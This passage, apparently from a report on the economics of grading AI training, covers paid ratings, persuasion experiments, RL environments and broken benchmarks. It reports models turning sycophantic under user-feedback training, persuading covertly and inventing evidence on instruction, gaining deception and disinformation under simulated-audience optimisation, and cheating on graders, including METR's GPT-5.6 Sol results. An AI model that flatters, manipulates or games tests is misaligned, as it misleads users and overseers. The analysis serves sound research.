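OpenAI's checks before release had missed the problem. Its automated evaluations looked good, but none of those it used to decide on a launch tested for sycophancy. A trial with a small group of users suggested that people liked the new model. Such trials measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, so, like the new reward signal, they gave good scores to replies that pleased users for the wrong reasons. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and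 launched the model, which it later called the wrong decision.

The episode is better evidence about free votes from users than about paid comparisons. A laboratory can tell its paid raters to penalise flattery, but a user who wants reassurance about a decision may welcome it. Chandna and colleagues stress the same difference and regard optimisation on user feedback as a case where the incentive to mislead has already affected real products.

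### What a more reliable grade costs

The simplest remedy is to give graders more time. Wen and colleagues paid readers up to $3 for three minutes. At $1 a minute, a 15-minute reading of the whole passage costs $15, and having three to five people do it costs $45 to $75, well above the $8 to $14 estimated earlier for one graded attempt at a software repair. A short reply is therefore cheap to grade only if a quick judgement is good enough. Specialists cost more still, since one who charges $100 an hour and takes 15 minutes costs $25 per judgement.

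Giving models more information can also make training more expensive. When Chandna and colleagues gave their models the full stories, each run used eight Nvidia A100 processors for about three days, or about 576 processor-hours. At an assumed $2 an hour, that is about $1,150 per run, not counting any payment to raters.

Correcting for length takes more statistics and less reading. Engineers can add a term to the Bradley-Terry formula for the difference in length between the two replies:

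P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b) + γ × (length of a − length of b))

They fit γ (gamma) together with the scores, then drop the length term when they use the reward model in training. The same approach works for other features that a program can count, such as headings or bullet points. But longer replies are sometimes better because they contain more useful detail. To separate useful detail from padding, a team needs comparisons in which length changes while the content stays the same. If comparisons cost $1 each and half the budget goes on these controls, each remaining comparison effectively costs $2.

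To reduce sycophancy, Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever a reply endorses a user's false belief. They derive the smallest penalty that keeps the model from becoming more sycophantic than it was before RLHF, and prove that it changes the rest of the trained model's behaviour as little as possible. They didn't test this exact penalty in training, but they cite earlier experiments in which a similar one reduced sycophancy. To use it, a laboratory would have to know which prompts contain false beliefs and run a detector on every reply. The detector may miss implied agreement, and a model trained against it can learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

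Another option is to have one person write each prompt and someone else judge the replies. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this would reduce sycophancy, but it means paying a second person to read and understand each prompt.

Software can also help raters check replies. Wen and colleagues list AI critics that point out errors, programs that generate test cases, and debates between models, but they note that researchers had rarely tried these aids on subtle, misleading errors. An AI critique costs very little to generate, but if the rater spends two more minutes reading it, the judgement costs another $2 at Wen and colleagues' top rate. A simple program can look up every quotation in the source for almost nothing. It would have caught the invented quotations, but not the real sentences quoted misleadingly.

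A fully automatic detector would save the rater's time. Wen and colleagues tried a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. It separated good from bad outputs almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than guessing on the models from the RLHF experiment.

With an answer key, a laboratory can pay for careful judgement once and use it many times. The key moves the human work from J, the cost of judging each attempt, to T, the cost of making the task, in the earlier price identity. Spread over 320 attempts, a key that costs $45 to $75 adds 14 to 23 cents to each. Wen and colleagues' control runs used this kind of reward, and correctness rose. But the method needs a question with a settled answer. There is no answer key for which of two 300-word arguments for a congestion charge is better,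 so a person, or a model that imitates one, has to judge each new argument.

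## Grading persuasion by measured belief change

If the aim is to persuade people to support a congestion charge, the listener's change of opinion is the score. Nobody needs an answer key or has to decide which of two arguments is better, but each grade takes a whole conversation.

### Asking twice

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports three experiments that measured belief change between December 2024 and May 2025. The experiments tested 19 language models on 707 political positions. They had 76,977 participants, including 42,357 different people, some of whom took part more than once. All were UK adults signed up to Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research.

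Each participant read a position, for example that the UK should reach net zero emissions by 2050 even if food, fuel and housing cost more. They then answered three questions on a scale from 0 to 100: how strongly they supported the policy, whether it was a bad idea, and whether it would have good consequences. The researchers reversed the second answer so a high number always meant agreement. Someone who answered 40, 55 and 47 would have an average score of 44, because the 55 becomes 45 when reversed.

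The participant then explained this view in writing and talked with a model. The model had instructions to persuade the participant without revealing that aim. Participants could leave after two turns and still be paid, but on average they stayed for seven turns and nine minutes. Afterwards they answered the three questions again.

A control group talked with a model about something unpolitical, such as dogs, office work or printed books. The persuasive effect is a difference between groups:

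persuasive effect = average final score after political conversations − average final score in the control group

If both groups start at 50, and one finishes at 60 and the other at 51, the effect is 9 points. The researchers also adjusted for each person's starting score, which makes the estimate more precise.

A month after talking with GPT-4o, participants retained between 36% and 42% of the initial change in opinion. In one part of the first experiment, a conversation initially moved opinion by 8.8 points and a 200-word message from the same model moved it by 6.1. After a month, the remaining effects were 3.2 and 3.0 points. A score taken straight after the conversation therefore included an advantage for dialogue that nearly disappeared within a month. Waiting a month would measure lasting change better, but it would be slow for a laboratory that retrains its models on weekly batches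 of data.

A single listener's change in belief is also a noisy grade. The standard errors in Hackenburg and colleagues' study imply that final scores still had a standard deviation of about 15 points after adjusting for starting views. That is larger than the average effect of most of the models tested. If one person moves by 20 points, the argument may have been unusually good, or the person may have been unusually easy to convince.

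### Choosing the most persuasive reply

These grades can still train a reward model when averaged over enough conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues used 56,283 conversations from their first experiment to train a version of GPT-4o as a reward model. They cut each conversation off after every turn and had the model predict, from the text so far, how persuasive the whole conversation would be. It also predicted the listener's next message, whether the listener gave the latest reply a thumbs-up, and how the listener would rate the conversation. These extra tasks made the model less likely to memorise its examples instead of learning a general pattern.

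In the later experiments, the conversational model generated 12 candidate replies to each message from the participant, or 20 in the third experiment. This reward model scored them all, and the participant saw only the one with the highest score.

The researchers used the reward model to search among replies that the speaker could already write, leaving the speaker's parameters unchanged. RLHF would have trained the speaker to write high-scoring replies at the first attempt. The experiment shows that a reward model can learn to recognise persuasive replies from belief change, but it does not show how persuasive a speaker would become after training on those scores.

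| Model | Persuasive effect alone | With the reward model choosing |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.9 points | 9.0 points |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 7.6 | 9.8 |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 version | 8.6 | 8.9 |
| Grok 3 | 9.1 | 9.7 |
| GPT-4.5 | 10.5 | 11.8 |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 version | 11.8 | 12.7 |

In the second experiment, selection added 2.32 points to an average effect of 7.3 across the open Llama models. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that it raised the 8-billion-parameter model's effect from about 6 points to 9, which made that model at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. For models that their developers had already post-trained, selection had no detectable effect in the second experiment and added 0.80 points in the third. The weighted average gain for these models was 0.63 points, on top of an effect of 9.8.

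A simple statistical model helps to explain the difference. If the persuasiveness of the candidate replies follows a bell curve, the expected gain from choosing the one with the highest score is

gain ≈ c × ρ × s

Here s is the standard deviation of the candidates' true persuasiveness, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between the reward model's scores and that persuasiveness. The factor c depends only on the number of candidates. It is about 1.63 for 12 candidates and 1.87 for 20, so going from 12 to 20 raises the gain by only 15%. When the candidates are nearly alike, s is small and even a perfect reward model gains little by choosing among them. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest this happened with the developers' models, whose replies may have been more consistent. Each conversation also used a single persuasion strategy, such as storytelling or citing evidence. Letting the reward model choose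 between strategies would have increased s, so the researchers regard their gains as a likely lower bound.

They also tried imitation, which did change the speaker's parameters, by training the Llama models on 9,270 highly persuasive conversations. The effect rose by 0.26 points, which could easily be chance. Noise in the grades may be part of the reason. The researchers had selected the quarter of conversations in which listeners moved furthest beyond what their starting views and backgrounds predicted. Because people vary so much, many of those conversations probably paired an ordinary argument with a receptive listener, and the models were trained to imitate those arguments too.

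### How persuasive ordinary training makes a model

AI labs don't normally train chatbots to change political opinions, so the claim that cheap grading made models persuasive depends more on what ordinary post-training does.

Across all conditions in the third experiment, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.50 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version. That difference is larger than the average gain from the reward model, and larger than the 3.19 points that Hackenburg and colleagues would expect from 100 times as much pretraining compute. They attribute it to post-training because they believe the two versions are the same size. But they couldn't see OpenAI's methods, so they couldn't tell whether preference comparisons, users' votes, imitation or something else was responsible.

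Their results for an open model, Alibaba's Qwen1.5 72B, allow a similar comparison. When the researchers tuned the pretrained model themselves on ordinary dialogues, it had an effect of 6.3 points. Alibaba's own chat version, with the same number of parameters and the same amount of pretraining, had an effect of 8.7 points. Alibaba's post-training seems to have increased the effect, although the lightly tuned version already achieved about 72% of the chat version's effect.

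That lightly tuned version is one of several that are evidence against a strong form of the causal claim. To compare models of different sizes fairly, Hackenburg and colleagues trained ten pretrained models in the same way, to imitate 100,000 conversations from UltraChat, a public collection of general dialogues unrelated to persuasion. They used no preference comparisons or reward model at this stage. In the first experiment, Llama 3.1 405B with this training moved opinion by 8.7 points, while GPT-4o, with all of OpenAI's post-training, moved it by 8.4.

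Among the models tuned in this way, each tenfold increase in pretraining compute added about 1.8 points of belief change. The smallest model, with half a billion parameters, changed beliefs by only 1.2 points. Since the tuning was the same for all the models, the improvement came from pretraining. A model trained on more text has more facts and arguments to use, whether or not a rater has graded its replies.

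Human grades may still have influenced the models indirectly. Before using UltraChat, the researchers removed replies with phrases such as "As an AI language model", which suggests that a chatbot wrote them. If that chatbot was trained with RLHF, the Llama and Qwen models could have picked up some of the habits that raters had rewarded. The experiment shows that persuasion doesn't require direct preference training, but it can't show how a model would argue if human preferences had never influenced its training data.

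### More claims and less accuracy

The most persuasive models tended to give listeners many facts. Hackenburg and colleagues used GPT-4o to extract 466,769 checkable claims from the conversations and a version with web search to rate each one from 0 to 100 for accuracy. On a sample of 198 messages, the ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of two professional fact-checkers.

An instruction to use facts and evidence produced an effect of 10.6 points, against 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. It also did better than instructions to tell stories, appeal to the listener's moral values or begin by drawing out the listener's views. Across the instructions, each additional claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Tailoring the argument to the individual, which many people had feared most, added less than half a point on average.

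Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate, but the share usually fell as persuasion rose. When the reward model chose replies for the Llama models, they made 1.15 more claims per conversation, and the accurate share dropped by 2.2 percentage points. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 12.5 points less accurate than its predecessor. Only 62% of its claims were accurate when its instructions called for facts and evidence, compared with 78% under other instructions. Imitation raised accuracy by 4.9 points but did not clearly increase persuasion.

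False claims don't seem to have been what persuaded people. When the researchers told Llama 3.1 405B to invent evidence whenever that would work better than the truth, its accuracy fell by a further 2.5 points, but it was no more persuasive than when told to use real information. In *How do AI models persuade?*, a summary for general readers, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which ran the study with four universities, offers a possible explanation: a model that keeps adding claims may run out of reliable facts and turn to weaker material.

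Whatever the cause of the inaccurate claims, a grade based on belief change does nothing to discourage them. Someone can at least rerun a program that hacked a software test, but a listener who has accepted a false statistic just reports a higher number. In the 500 conversations that a statistical model predicted would be most persuasive, the average effect was 15.9 points, and 26.1 among people who were initially opposed. The AI models made an average of 22.5 claims in each of these conversations, and 30% of the claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% across all conditions.

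### What a persuasion grade costs

The 56,283 conversations behind the reward model took about 8,400 hours at nine minutes each, or roughly four years of full-time work for one person. At an assumed wage of $12 an hour, that is $1.80 per conversation and about $101,000 in all. Participants also answered questions before and after each conversation. If the whole session took 15 minutes, the cost would rise to $3 per conversation and about $169,000 in all. Barnes's 2021 estimate comes to $3.33 per conversation.

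Computing adds little to the cost. At the price of $15 per million tokens used earlier, eight replies of 300 words cost about 5 cents. If the model writes 12 candidates for each reply, the cost rises to about 58 cents, plus the expense of scoring them. A laboratory that relied on selecting among candidates would pay this extra amount in every conversation, whereas a retrained model would write each reply only once.

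A belief-change grade therefore costs more than the $0.10 to $0.70 that Liu and colleagues gave for a preference comparison, and two or three times Lambert's figure of about $1. But it costs well below the $10 that Lambert gives for some expert comparisons, and less than the $8 to $14 estimated for a graded attempt at a software repair. At the assumed wage, a contract of $500,000, which Lambert calls small, would pay for nearly 280,000 nine-minute conversations.

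The reward model also spreads this expense over many replies. Participants in the later experiments sent about 107,000 messages to speakers that used it, and each message prompted 12 or 20 new candidate replies. The reward model scored roughly 1.7 million replies in total, so the original conversations cost about 6 cents per scored reply.

The noise makes persuasion grades more expensive than their unit price suggests. Selection by the reward model added 2.32 points for the Llama models. With a standard deviation of 15 points, a randomly chosen conversation with selection would produce a better result than one without it only about 54% of the time. A team would need around 680 conversations of each kind, costing about $2,500, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If raters preferred one style of argument 60% of the time, a team could detect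 that with some 200 comparisons for about $200, but those comparisons would measure approval instead of belief change.

Replacing the conversation with a short text makes belief change cheaper to test. The 200-word messages in the study moved opinion by 6 to 7 points, and most people can read one in under a minute. If the questions take another two minutes, the grade costs about 60 cents at the same wage, which is within the range for a preference comparison. The conversation adds 3 to 4 points of immediate effect and accounts for most of the extra cost of the longer test.

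The wage pays for participants' attention as well as their answers. AISI notes that the strongest effects came from long, information-dense conversations, and that it is unclear whether people would choose to have them outside a survey. A reward model trained on paid participants' belief changes may learn to favour replies that persuade only people who are willing to keep reading.

### Training on audience reactions

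Using simulated listeners removes the need to pay human ones. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, optimised language models to compete for the approval of simulated audiences in selling products, winning elections and attracting engagement on social media.

The models became more successful and less honest:

| Setting | Gain with the simulated audience | Accompanying changes |
|---|---|---|
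| Sales | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
| Elections | 4.9% more votes | 22.3% more disinformation, 12.5% more populist rhetoric |
| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation, 16.3% more promotion of harmful behaviour |

This happened even when the models had explicit instructions to stay truthful. Disinformation on social media rose by far the most, to almost three times its original level, while engagement rose modestly.

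These results are better evidence about the side effects of such training than about persuasion. A simulated voter responds the way a program predicts a person would, so a model can win its vote by exploiting flaws in the prediction, which is a form of reward hacking. The gains in votes and sales might therefore shrink or vanish with real people. The deceptive text would still be a problem, because the model would produce it for real users too.

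Models have also been trained on real people's reactions, but not always with belief change as the score. OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025 used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from real users, which recorded whether they liked a reply. The imitation run by Hackenburg and colleagues used real listeners' changes of opinion, but it copied successful conversations without penalising unsuccessful ones. Neither case shows what would happen if a laboratory used reinforcement learning to increase belief change in real people. Such training could increase belief change more than selecting from 12 candidate replies does, because it can make the speaker produce arguments that would almost never appear among those candidates. It would also give the speaker many more chances to find replies that the reward model overrates.

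## Building an environment and a grader for a long task

A laboratory could hire people to grade long work, as it does to compare short replies. It would show a rater two finished repairs or financial reports and ask which is better, but the rater would need a long time to give an informed answer.

### Why raters can't grade long work quickly

In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) measured how long experts take to judge the results of long tasks. They collected real tasks from professionals in 44 occupations, who had 14 years of experience on average. The finished work consisted of files such as spreadsheets, slide decks and design drawings. For 220 of the tasks, experts from the same occupation ranked unlabelled pieces of work, some by people and some by AI models. An expert's first assessment of a model's work took 109 minutes on average, which cost $86 at the median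 wage for the occupation. Doing the task took a professional 404 minutes and cost $361, so judging the work cost about a quarter as much as producing it. Patwardhan and colleagues think median wages understate what such experienced people charge.

Expert review costs much more during training, because many algorithms need scores for dozens of attempts at the same task. Reviewing 64 attempts at 109 minutes each would take 116 hours and cost about $5,500, and a second training run would cost the same. Reviewers would get faster as they saw more attempts at one task, but they would have to get much faster to match the price of an automatic grader. A task with its own automatic grader costs less than expert review once the model has made 24 attempts, even at $2,000, the top of the usual price range.

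The experts' grades were also noisy, with two experts agreeing on 71% of comparisons. OpenAI trained an automatic grader to imitate the experts, and it agreed with them 66% of the time. Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend human experts.

Longer work takes longer to review. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on reproducing the results of machine-learning papers from scratch, which takes human experts at least several days. Grading one attempt could take an expert tens of hours. At an assumed $100 an hour, a 20-hour review costs $2,000, as much as an expensive task and its grader.

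Raters who only take a quick look can miss many mistakes. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, they approved nearly half of the wrong programs a model wrote after RLHF, and those programs were short. A hurried rater has more chances to miss a mistake in a repair with several hundred steps.

Laboratories pay experts to define success in advance, in a form that a program can check. Most of the human work then goes into making the task rather than grading each attempt, as with a test that has an answer key.

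### The starting state, the actions and the instructions

The software repair from earlier is one example of such a task. For an office example, suppose a model is given a copy of a sales database such as Salesforce and must find every customer whose contract ends in March and assign each one to a new account manager.

Both jobs must start from the same state on every attempt, or the scores won't be comparable. For the repair, the builder takes the version of the code from just before the original developers fixed the bug and installs the right programming language and libraries. Everything usually goes into a container, a sealed bundle of software that starts in the same condition each time. Even small differences in the setup can change the results. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that in SWE-bench, a public collection of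 bug-fixing problems released in 2023, some tests could fail just because of the operating system or the version of Python.

A copied application takes more work because the builder has to recreate the product. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) reports that environment companies hire overseas developers to reproduce the screens of sites such as DoorDash. The copy also has to behave like the original. One lab researcher complained to Barber and Denain that many builders have an AI system write the copy, and that the result is buggy and useless for training.

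The builder then fills the application with believable data. In Sequoia Capital's recorded talk *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, Brendan Foody described an environment for legal work. Foody runs Mercor, which sells such environments and the labour of the experts who build them. Lawyers from large firms wrote a scenario based on a real project and outlined all the messages, emails and files that would go with it. AI models helped write the documents, which the builders put into a copy of Google's office software. In one task, the model had to work out the maximum liability of an oil tanker company by finding the relevant facts among the files.

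Next, the builder decides what the model may do. For the repair, it can usually run commands and edit files. In the sales database, it can click and type on a simulated screen, or send structured requests directly to the software. Kourabi and Patel describe tools that carry out the model's clicks and requests in the application and record every step. The model needs enough permitted actions to finish the task, but too many may let it reach the answer without doing the work.

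Task instructions can be short, and those in a collection from METR, a research organisation that measures how well AI systems work autonomously, range from a sentence or two to a few paragraphs. But instructions have to mention everything the grader will check, unless a competent worker could infer it from the material provided. This is difficult when the task comes from a real project, such as fixing a reported bug. The original developers could ask each other questions, so the written report may leave out things they settled in conversation.

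### Writing the grader

The usual grader for a bug repair runs the tests that fail because of the bug, along with tests that already pass and should continue to pass. The second set helps check that the repair hasn't broken anything else. In SWE-bench, the model isn't shown either set and succeeds only if every test passes.

Builders can check these tests against the original developers' fix. At least one test should fail before the fix, and every test that failed should pass after it. Kourabi and Patel describe an automated pipeline that applied this rule and several other filters to 450,000 code changes and kept 21,336 tasks.

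For the sales database, the grader can compare the final records with a correct set. It has to check the customers whose contracts don't end in March as well as those whose contracts do. Otherwise, a model that gave every customer a new manager would get full marks.

Many jobs have no single correct result. A memo or slide deck can be good in several different ways, so an expert writes a rubric, a list of specific requirements with a weight for each. Starace and colleagues arranged theirs as a tree, in which broad requirements divide into narrower ones. A judge marks each of the narrowest requirements as met (1) or not met (0), and the score of a broader one is a weighted average:

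score = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + …) / (w₁ + w₂ + …)

Suppose a rubric gives weight 1 to writing the code for an experiment and weight 3 to obtaining the published result. A model that writes correct code but gets the wrong result scores 25%. It would score zero under pass-or-fail grading, so the rubric makes the reward less sparse.

Rubrics are slow to write. The PaperBench team spent several weeks on the rubric for each paper, working with one of the paper's original authors. They divided the requirements until an expert who knew the paper could check each one in less than 15 minutes. This produced 8,316 requirements at the most detailed level for 20 papers, or about 416 per paper.

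Rubrics also bring back some of the cost of judging each attempt, because a person or an AI model has to read the work. An AI judge that used OpenAI's o3-mini cost about $66 per attempt at 2025 prices, or more than $4,200 for 64 attempts. Its grades agreed reasonably well with experts' grades, with an F1 score of 0.83. F1 combines the share of the judge's positive marks that are correct with the share of true positives it finds, and a perfect score is 1.

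The grader also needs testing. Foody said that Mercor has a model attempt a task ten times, scores the attempts, and then uses automated checks and human reviewers to see whether the scores match the purpose of the task. He also said that a model can't reliably write the rubric for its own mistakes, because perhaps half of the requirements would be wrong. Mercor profits when laboratories hire people to write rubrics, but his reasoning is plausible, since a model that could reliably list its own mistakes would have less need of the training.

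### Testing the task on people and models

If no model ever completes a task, the task may be very hard or it may be impossible. Builders can check by having someone attempt it from the same instructions as the model, without seeing the solution. If that person succeeds, the task is possible, but a failure doesn't show that it is impossible.

For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) had people complete every task in METR's collection at least once. They also timed over 800 human attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. At an assumed $100 an hour, those hours would cost about $253,000. On the tasks that took a minute or more, only 286 of 558 timed attempts succeeded, although the participants were skilled professionals. Some lacked the expertise a particular task required, and others gave up, partly because METR's payment scheme rewarded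 abandoning a hard task and starting another.

An outside solver gives a better test of whether a task's instructions are complete than someone who maintains the code, who may succeed by using knowledge that the instructions leave out. On a few repairs to METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. One repair took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81 minutes.

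Blind solving gets harder to afford as tasks get longer. After METR (2026) enlarged its collection in January, it had 31 tasks that would take a person eight hours or more. It had measured how long people took on only five of them and used estimates for the rest.

Builders then look for ways to score well without doing the job. They can run a strong model on the task many times and read the attempts that score suspiciously well. Design choices can also help prevent or catch cheating. Starace and colleagues copied each agent's finished code to a new machine and reran it before grading, to tell real results from numbers the agent had typed in. They let agents use the web but banned the original authors' code. A program searched the agents' logs for banned sites and sent suspicious cases to a person, which led the team to disqualify 10 of 646 runs. METR also took precautions against cheating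 by its human participants, and recorded their screens.

The last step is to adjust the difficulty. Several people told Barber and Denain that they wanted a pass rate of at least 2% to 3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts, because a model learns nothing from a task it always fails. One suggested mixing tasks with pass rates of 0%, 5% and 30%, since training on the easier ones may help the model solve the hardest. Once the pass rate reaches about 70%, a laboratory might stop using the task and move on to harder ones. Foody considers a task ideal if the model succeeds once or twice in 16 attempts, a pass rate of 6% to 13%.

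These rules involve some luck. If a model's true pass rate is p, then

chance of at least one success in n attempts = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a model's true pass rate on a task is 2%, it has a 73% chance of succeeding at least once in 64 attempts and a 92% chance in 128. A builder who rejects every task with no success in 64 attempts will discard about a quarter of these tasks. Doubling the number of attempts saves most of them but also doubles the computation the check needs. A task that suits this year's model may also be too easy for its successor.

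### What environments and tasks cost

Most tasks cost $200 to $2,000, according to figures Barber and Denain published by February 2026. One founder had heard of tasks at $20,000, but these were rare and usually involved especially complex software. Foody gave a wider range of $50 to $10,000 for tasks at Mercor. He said that ten hours of work by an expert earning $150 an hour costs $1,500 in labour alone, and Mercor adds a margin that depends on how unusual the task is.

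A copied application is a separate expense. Kourabi and Patel say that a copy of a website costs about $20,000 and that OpenAI has bought hundreds of them. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees estimated that a good copy of a complex product such as Slack costs about $300,000. However, one copied application may support hundreds of tasks, whereas a code repository often supports only one. If a $300,000 copy supports 300 tasks, it adds $1,000 to the cost of each, or about $3 per attempt at the 320 attempts per task assumed earlier.

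Two founders independently said that a laboratory pays four to five times as much for an exclusive environment, one that the seller won't offer to anyone else. At that rate, a task that normally costs $500 would cost $2,000 to $2,500. Exclusivity keeps the buyer's competitors from using the training material, but it also means the seller can't spread its expenses over several customers.

In September 2025, The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments during the following year. At $2,000 each, $1 billion would buy 500,000 tasks. Foody said that some leading laboratories might buy 50,000 tasks a month from Mercor, which would cost $100 million a month at the same price. The first claim comes from a press report of a discussion and the second from a seller describing his own business, so neither establishes what any laboratory has spent. Barber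 and Denain compare the $1 billion with OpenAI's projected spending of about $19 billion on computing for research and development in 2026. Environments are expensive next to human comparisons, but they are a small part of the cost of developing a model.

Supply is limited by more than money. One founder told Barber and Denain that finding experts is fairly easy, but managing them and checking their work is much harder. For example, managers have to make sure that contractors don't have an AI model write the tasks for them.

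### Tests that reject correct work

The best public evidence on how well graders work comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for comparing models. Benchmark graders have the same form as those used in training, and outsiders can inspect them.

OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 because the original SWE-bench contained many unfair problems. Three experts independently reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and the team kept 500. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the 500, chosen because its o3 model hadn't solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers examined each problem, and another team confirmed any fault they found. At least 59.4% of the 138 problems had serious flaws in the tests or the description.

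In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct repair didn't need. One of these problems involved changing pylint, a program that checks Python code. Its tests imported a function, `get_annotation`, that wasn't in the problem description, so a correct repair that gave the function any other name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests covered features missing from the description. A problem from the mathematics library SymPy described one bug, but its tests came from a change that had fixed three. Models often fixed the described bug but failed because of the other two.

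OpenAI chose to audit problems that its model found difficult, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. It corresponds to about 82 of the 500 problems, or 16%, and the 362 problems it didn't audit may also have flaws.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of longer and more realistic coding tasks, then audited that benchmark too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks as possibly faulty. AI agents investigated these tasks and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken and withdrew its recommendation.

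Some of these tests were so lenient that an incomplete repair could pass. The engineers considered this the main fault in 9.4% of all the tasks. The best models had passed 80.3% of the benchmark's tasks. If 30% of the tasks were broken, those models must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Lenient tests or copying could explain this. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

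METR had a similar experience, even though it designs many of its own tasks. In its January update, it removed 15 of its original 170 tasks and changed the definitions of 40 others, together 32% of the total. The usual reasons were confusing instructions, scoring errors, or tasks that a model could easily pass by reward hacking.

In training, a test that is too strict gives correct work a score of zero. If the test requires a function name that the model can't guess, every attempt fails and the laboratory wastes the computing time. A lenient test can do more harm because it rewards the wrong behaviour. Suppose that 8 of 64 attempts repair a program fully and another 8 repair only the part that the tests cover. All 16 receive the same reward, so half of the attempts that training reinforces are incomplete.

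Broken tasks also raise the price of the sound ones. If a laboratory pays $2,000 per task and 30% are broken, each sound task effectively costs about $2,860. Having five engineers each spend an hour checking a task, at an assumed $100 an hour, adds $500 to its price. Outsiders can't tell whether the tasks that laboratories buy for training are better or worse than these benchmarks, because most of that market is private.

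### Three measurements of one model

A flawed grader can also make it unclear how capable a model is. METR (2026) ran into this problem in June when it tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had previously tested with the same software for running agents. METR counted an attempt as cheating if the model exploited a fault in the test environment or used a method that the task prohibited. The result depended heavily on how METR scored those attempts:

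| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | over 270 hours | none published |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, although all three come from the same set of attempts. The middle estimate is so uncertain because excluding attempts that involved cheating removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. Even before that, only five of METR's 228 tasks involved 16 hours or more of work, according to The Decoder, a technology news site.

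METR didn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmark results and the long-term trend that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of the best existing models in software and research. OpenAI supplied some of those results and had the right to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says the review didn't change its conclusions. METR also noted that the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

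METR could calculate the time horizon in three ways because it had checked the finished attempts for cheating. During training, an automatic grader counts a successful exploit as a success unless the laboratory adds a similar check. A program can flag suspicious attempts, as Starace and colleagues' program did, but a person still has to read some of them, and each may be several hundred steps long. The laboratory built the grader to avoid paying experts to read attempts, but it has to pay for more of that reading when the model cheats more often.

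## The time and compute that long attempts take

Even after a laboratory has built a task and tested its grader, it gets no score until a model attempts the task. A long attempt can take hours, during which the laboratory pays for computing and waits for the score.

### How an attempt grows

In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied eight models on the 500 repairs in SWE-bench Verified, with four attempts at each. In one attempt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 took 31 rounds to fix a problem in astropy, an astronomy library. It started with a plan, and by round 10 it was reading a test file and writing a short program to reproduce the problem. It ran the tests in round 23 and summarised the fix in round 31. In a typical round, the model makes one tool call, then rereads the whole conversation, including the new result, before writing anything else.

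This rereading adds up quickly. If each of N rounds adds k tokens, then

tokens read = k + 2k + … + Nk = k × N(N + 1) / 2

At 2,000 tokens per round, an attempt of 100 rounds produces a transcript of 200,000 tokens, but the model reads about 10 million because it rereads the transcript each round. Doubling the number of rounds roughly quadruples the reading. Providers store the results of processing earlier text and charge much less for rereading it, but Bai and colleagues found that rereading was still the largest part of Sonnet 4.5's bill in every phase of the work. Across the models, a repair used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a conversation about code.

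The stored work also takes up memory. It can grow to tens of gigabytes for a single long attempt, according to *WAR* (2026), a paper on scheduling such attempts. This memory use limits how many attempts the same chips can run at once.

The cost of a long attempt is hard to predict. When a model tried the same repair four times, its most expensive attempt cost about twice as much as its cheapest. Bai and colleagues found that accuracy stopped improving beyond a moderate cost, and that models in the expensive attempts often opened and edited the same files repeatedly. The eight models also tended to use more tokens on repairs that they all failed than on repairs that they all completed. In training, a laboratory may therefore pay the most for attempts that earn no reward.

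### Mechanize's estimate and its critics

The $7.50 per attempt used earlier comes from the estimate that Mechanize published in August 2025. Erdil and colleagues started from transcripts of about 20,000 tokens for a SWE-bench Verified problem and about 100,000 for the newest training tasks they knew of. Epoch AI had observed transcripts growing fivefold per year, so they projected 500,000 tokens for the year ahead:

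500,000 tokens × $15 per million × 64 attempts = $480 per training run

$480 × 5 runs = $2,400 per task

They argued that a laboratory would waste most of that computing if it spent only $100 on the task itself. They also forecast that laboratories, which are Mechanize's customers, would soon pay a few thousand dollars per task. Half a year later, most of the prices Barber and Denain heard were still $2,000 or less.

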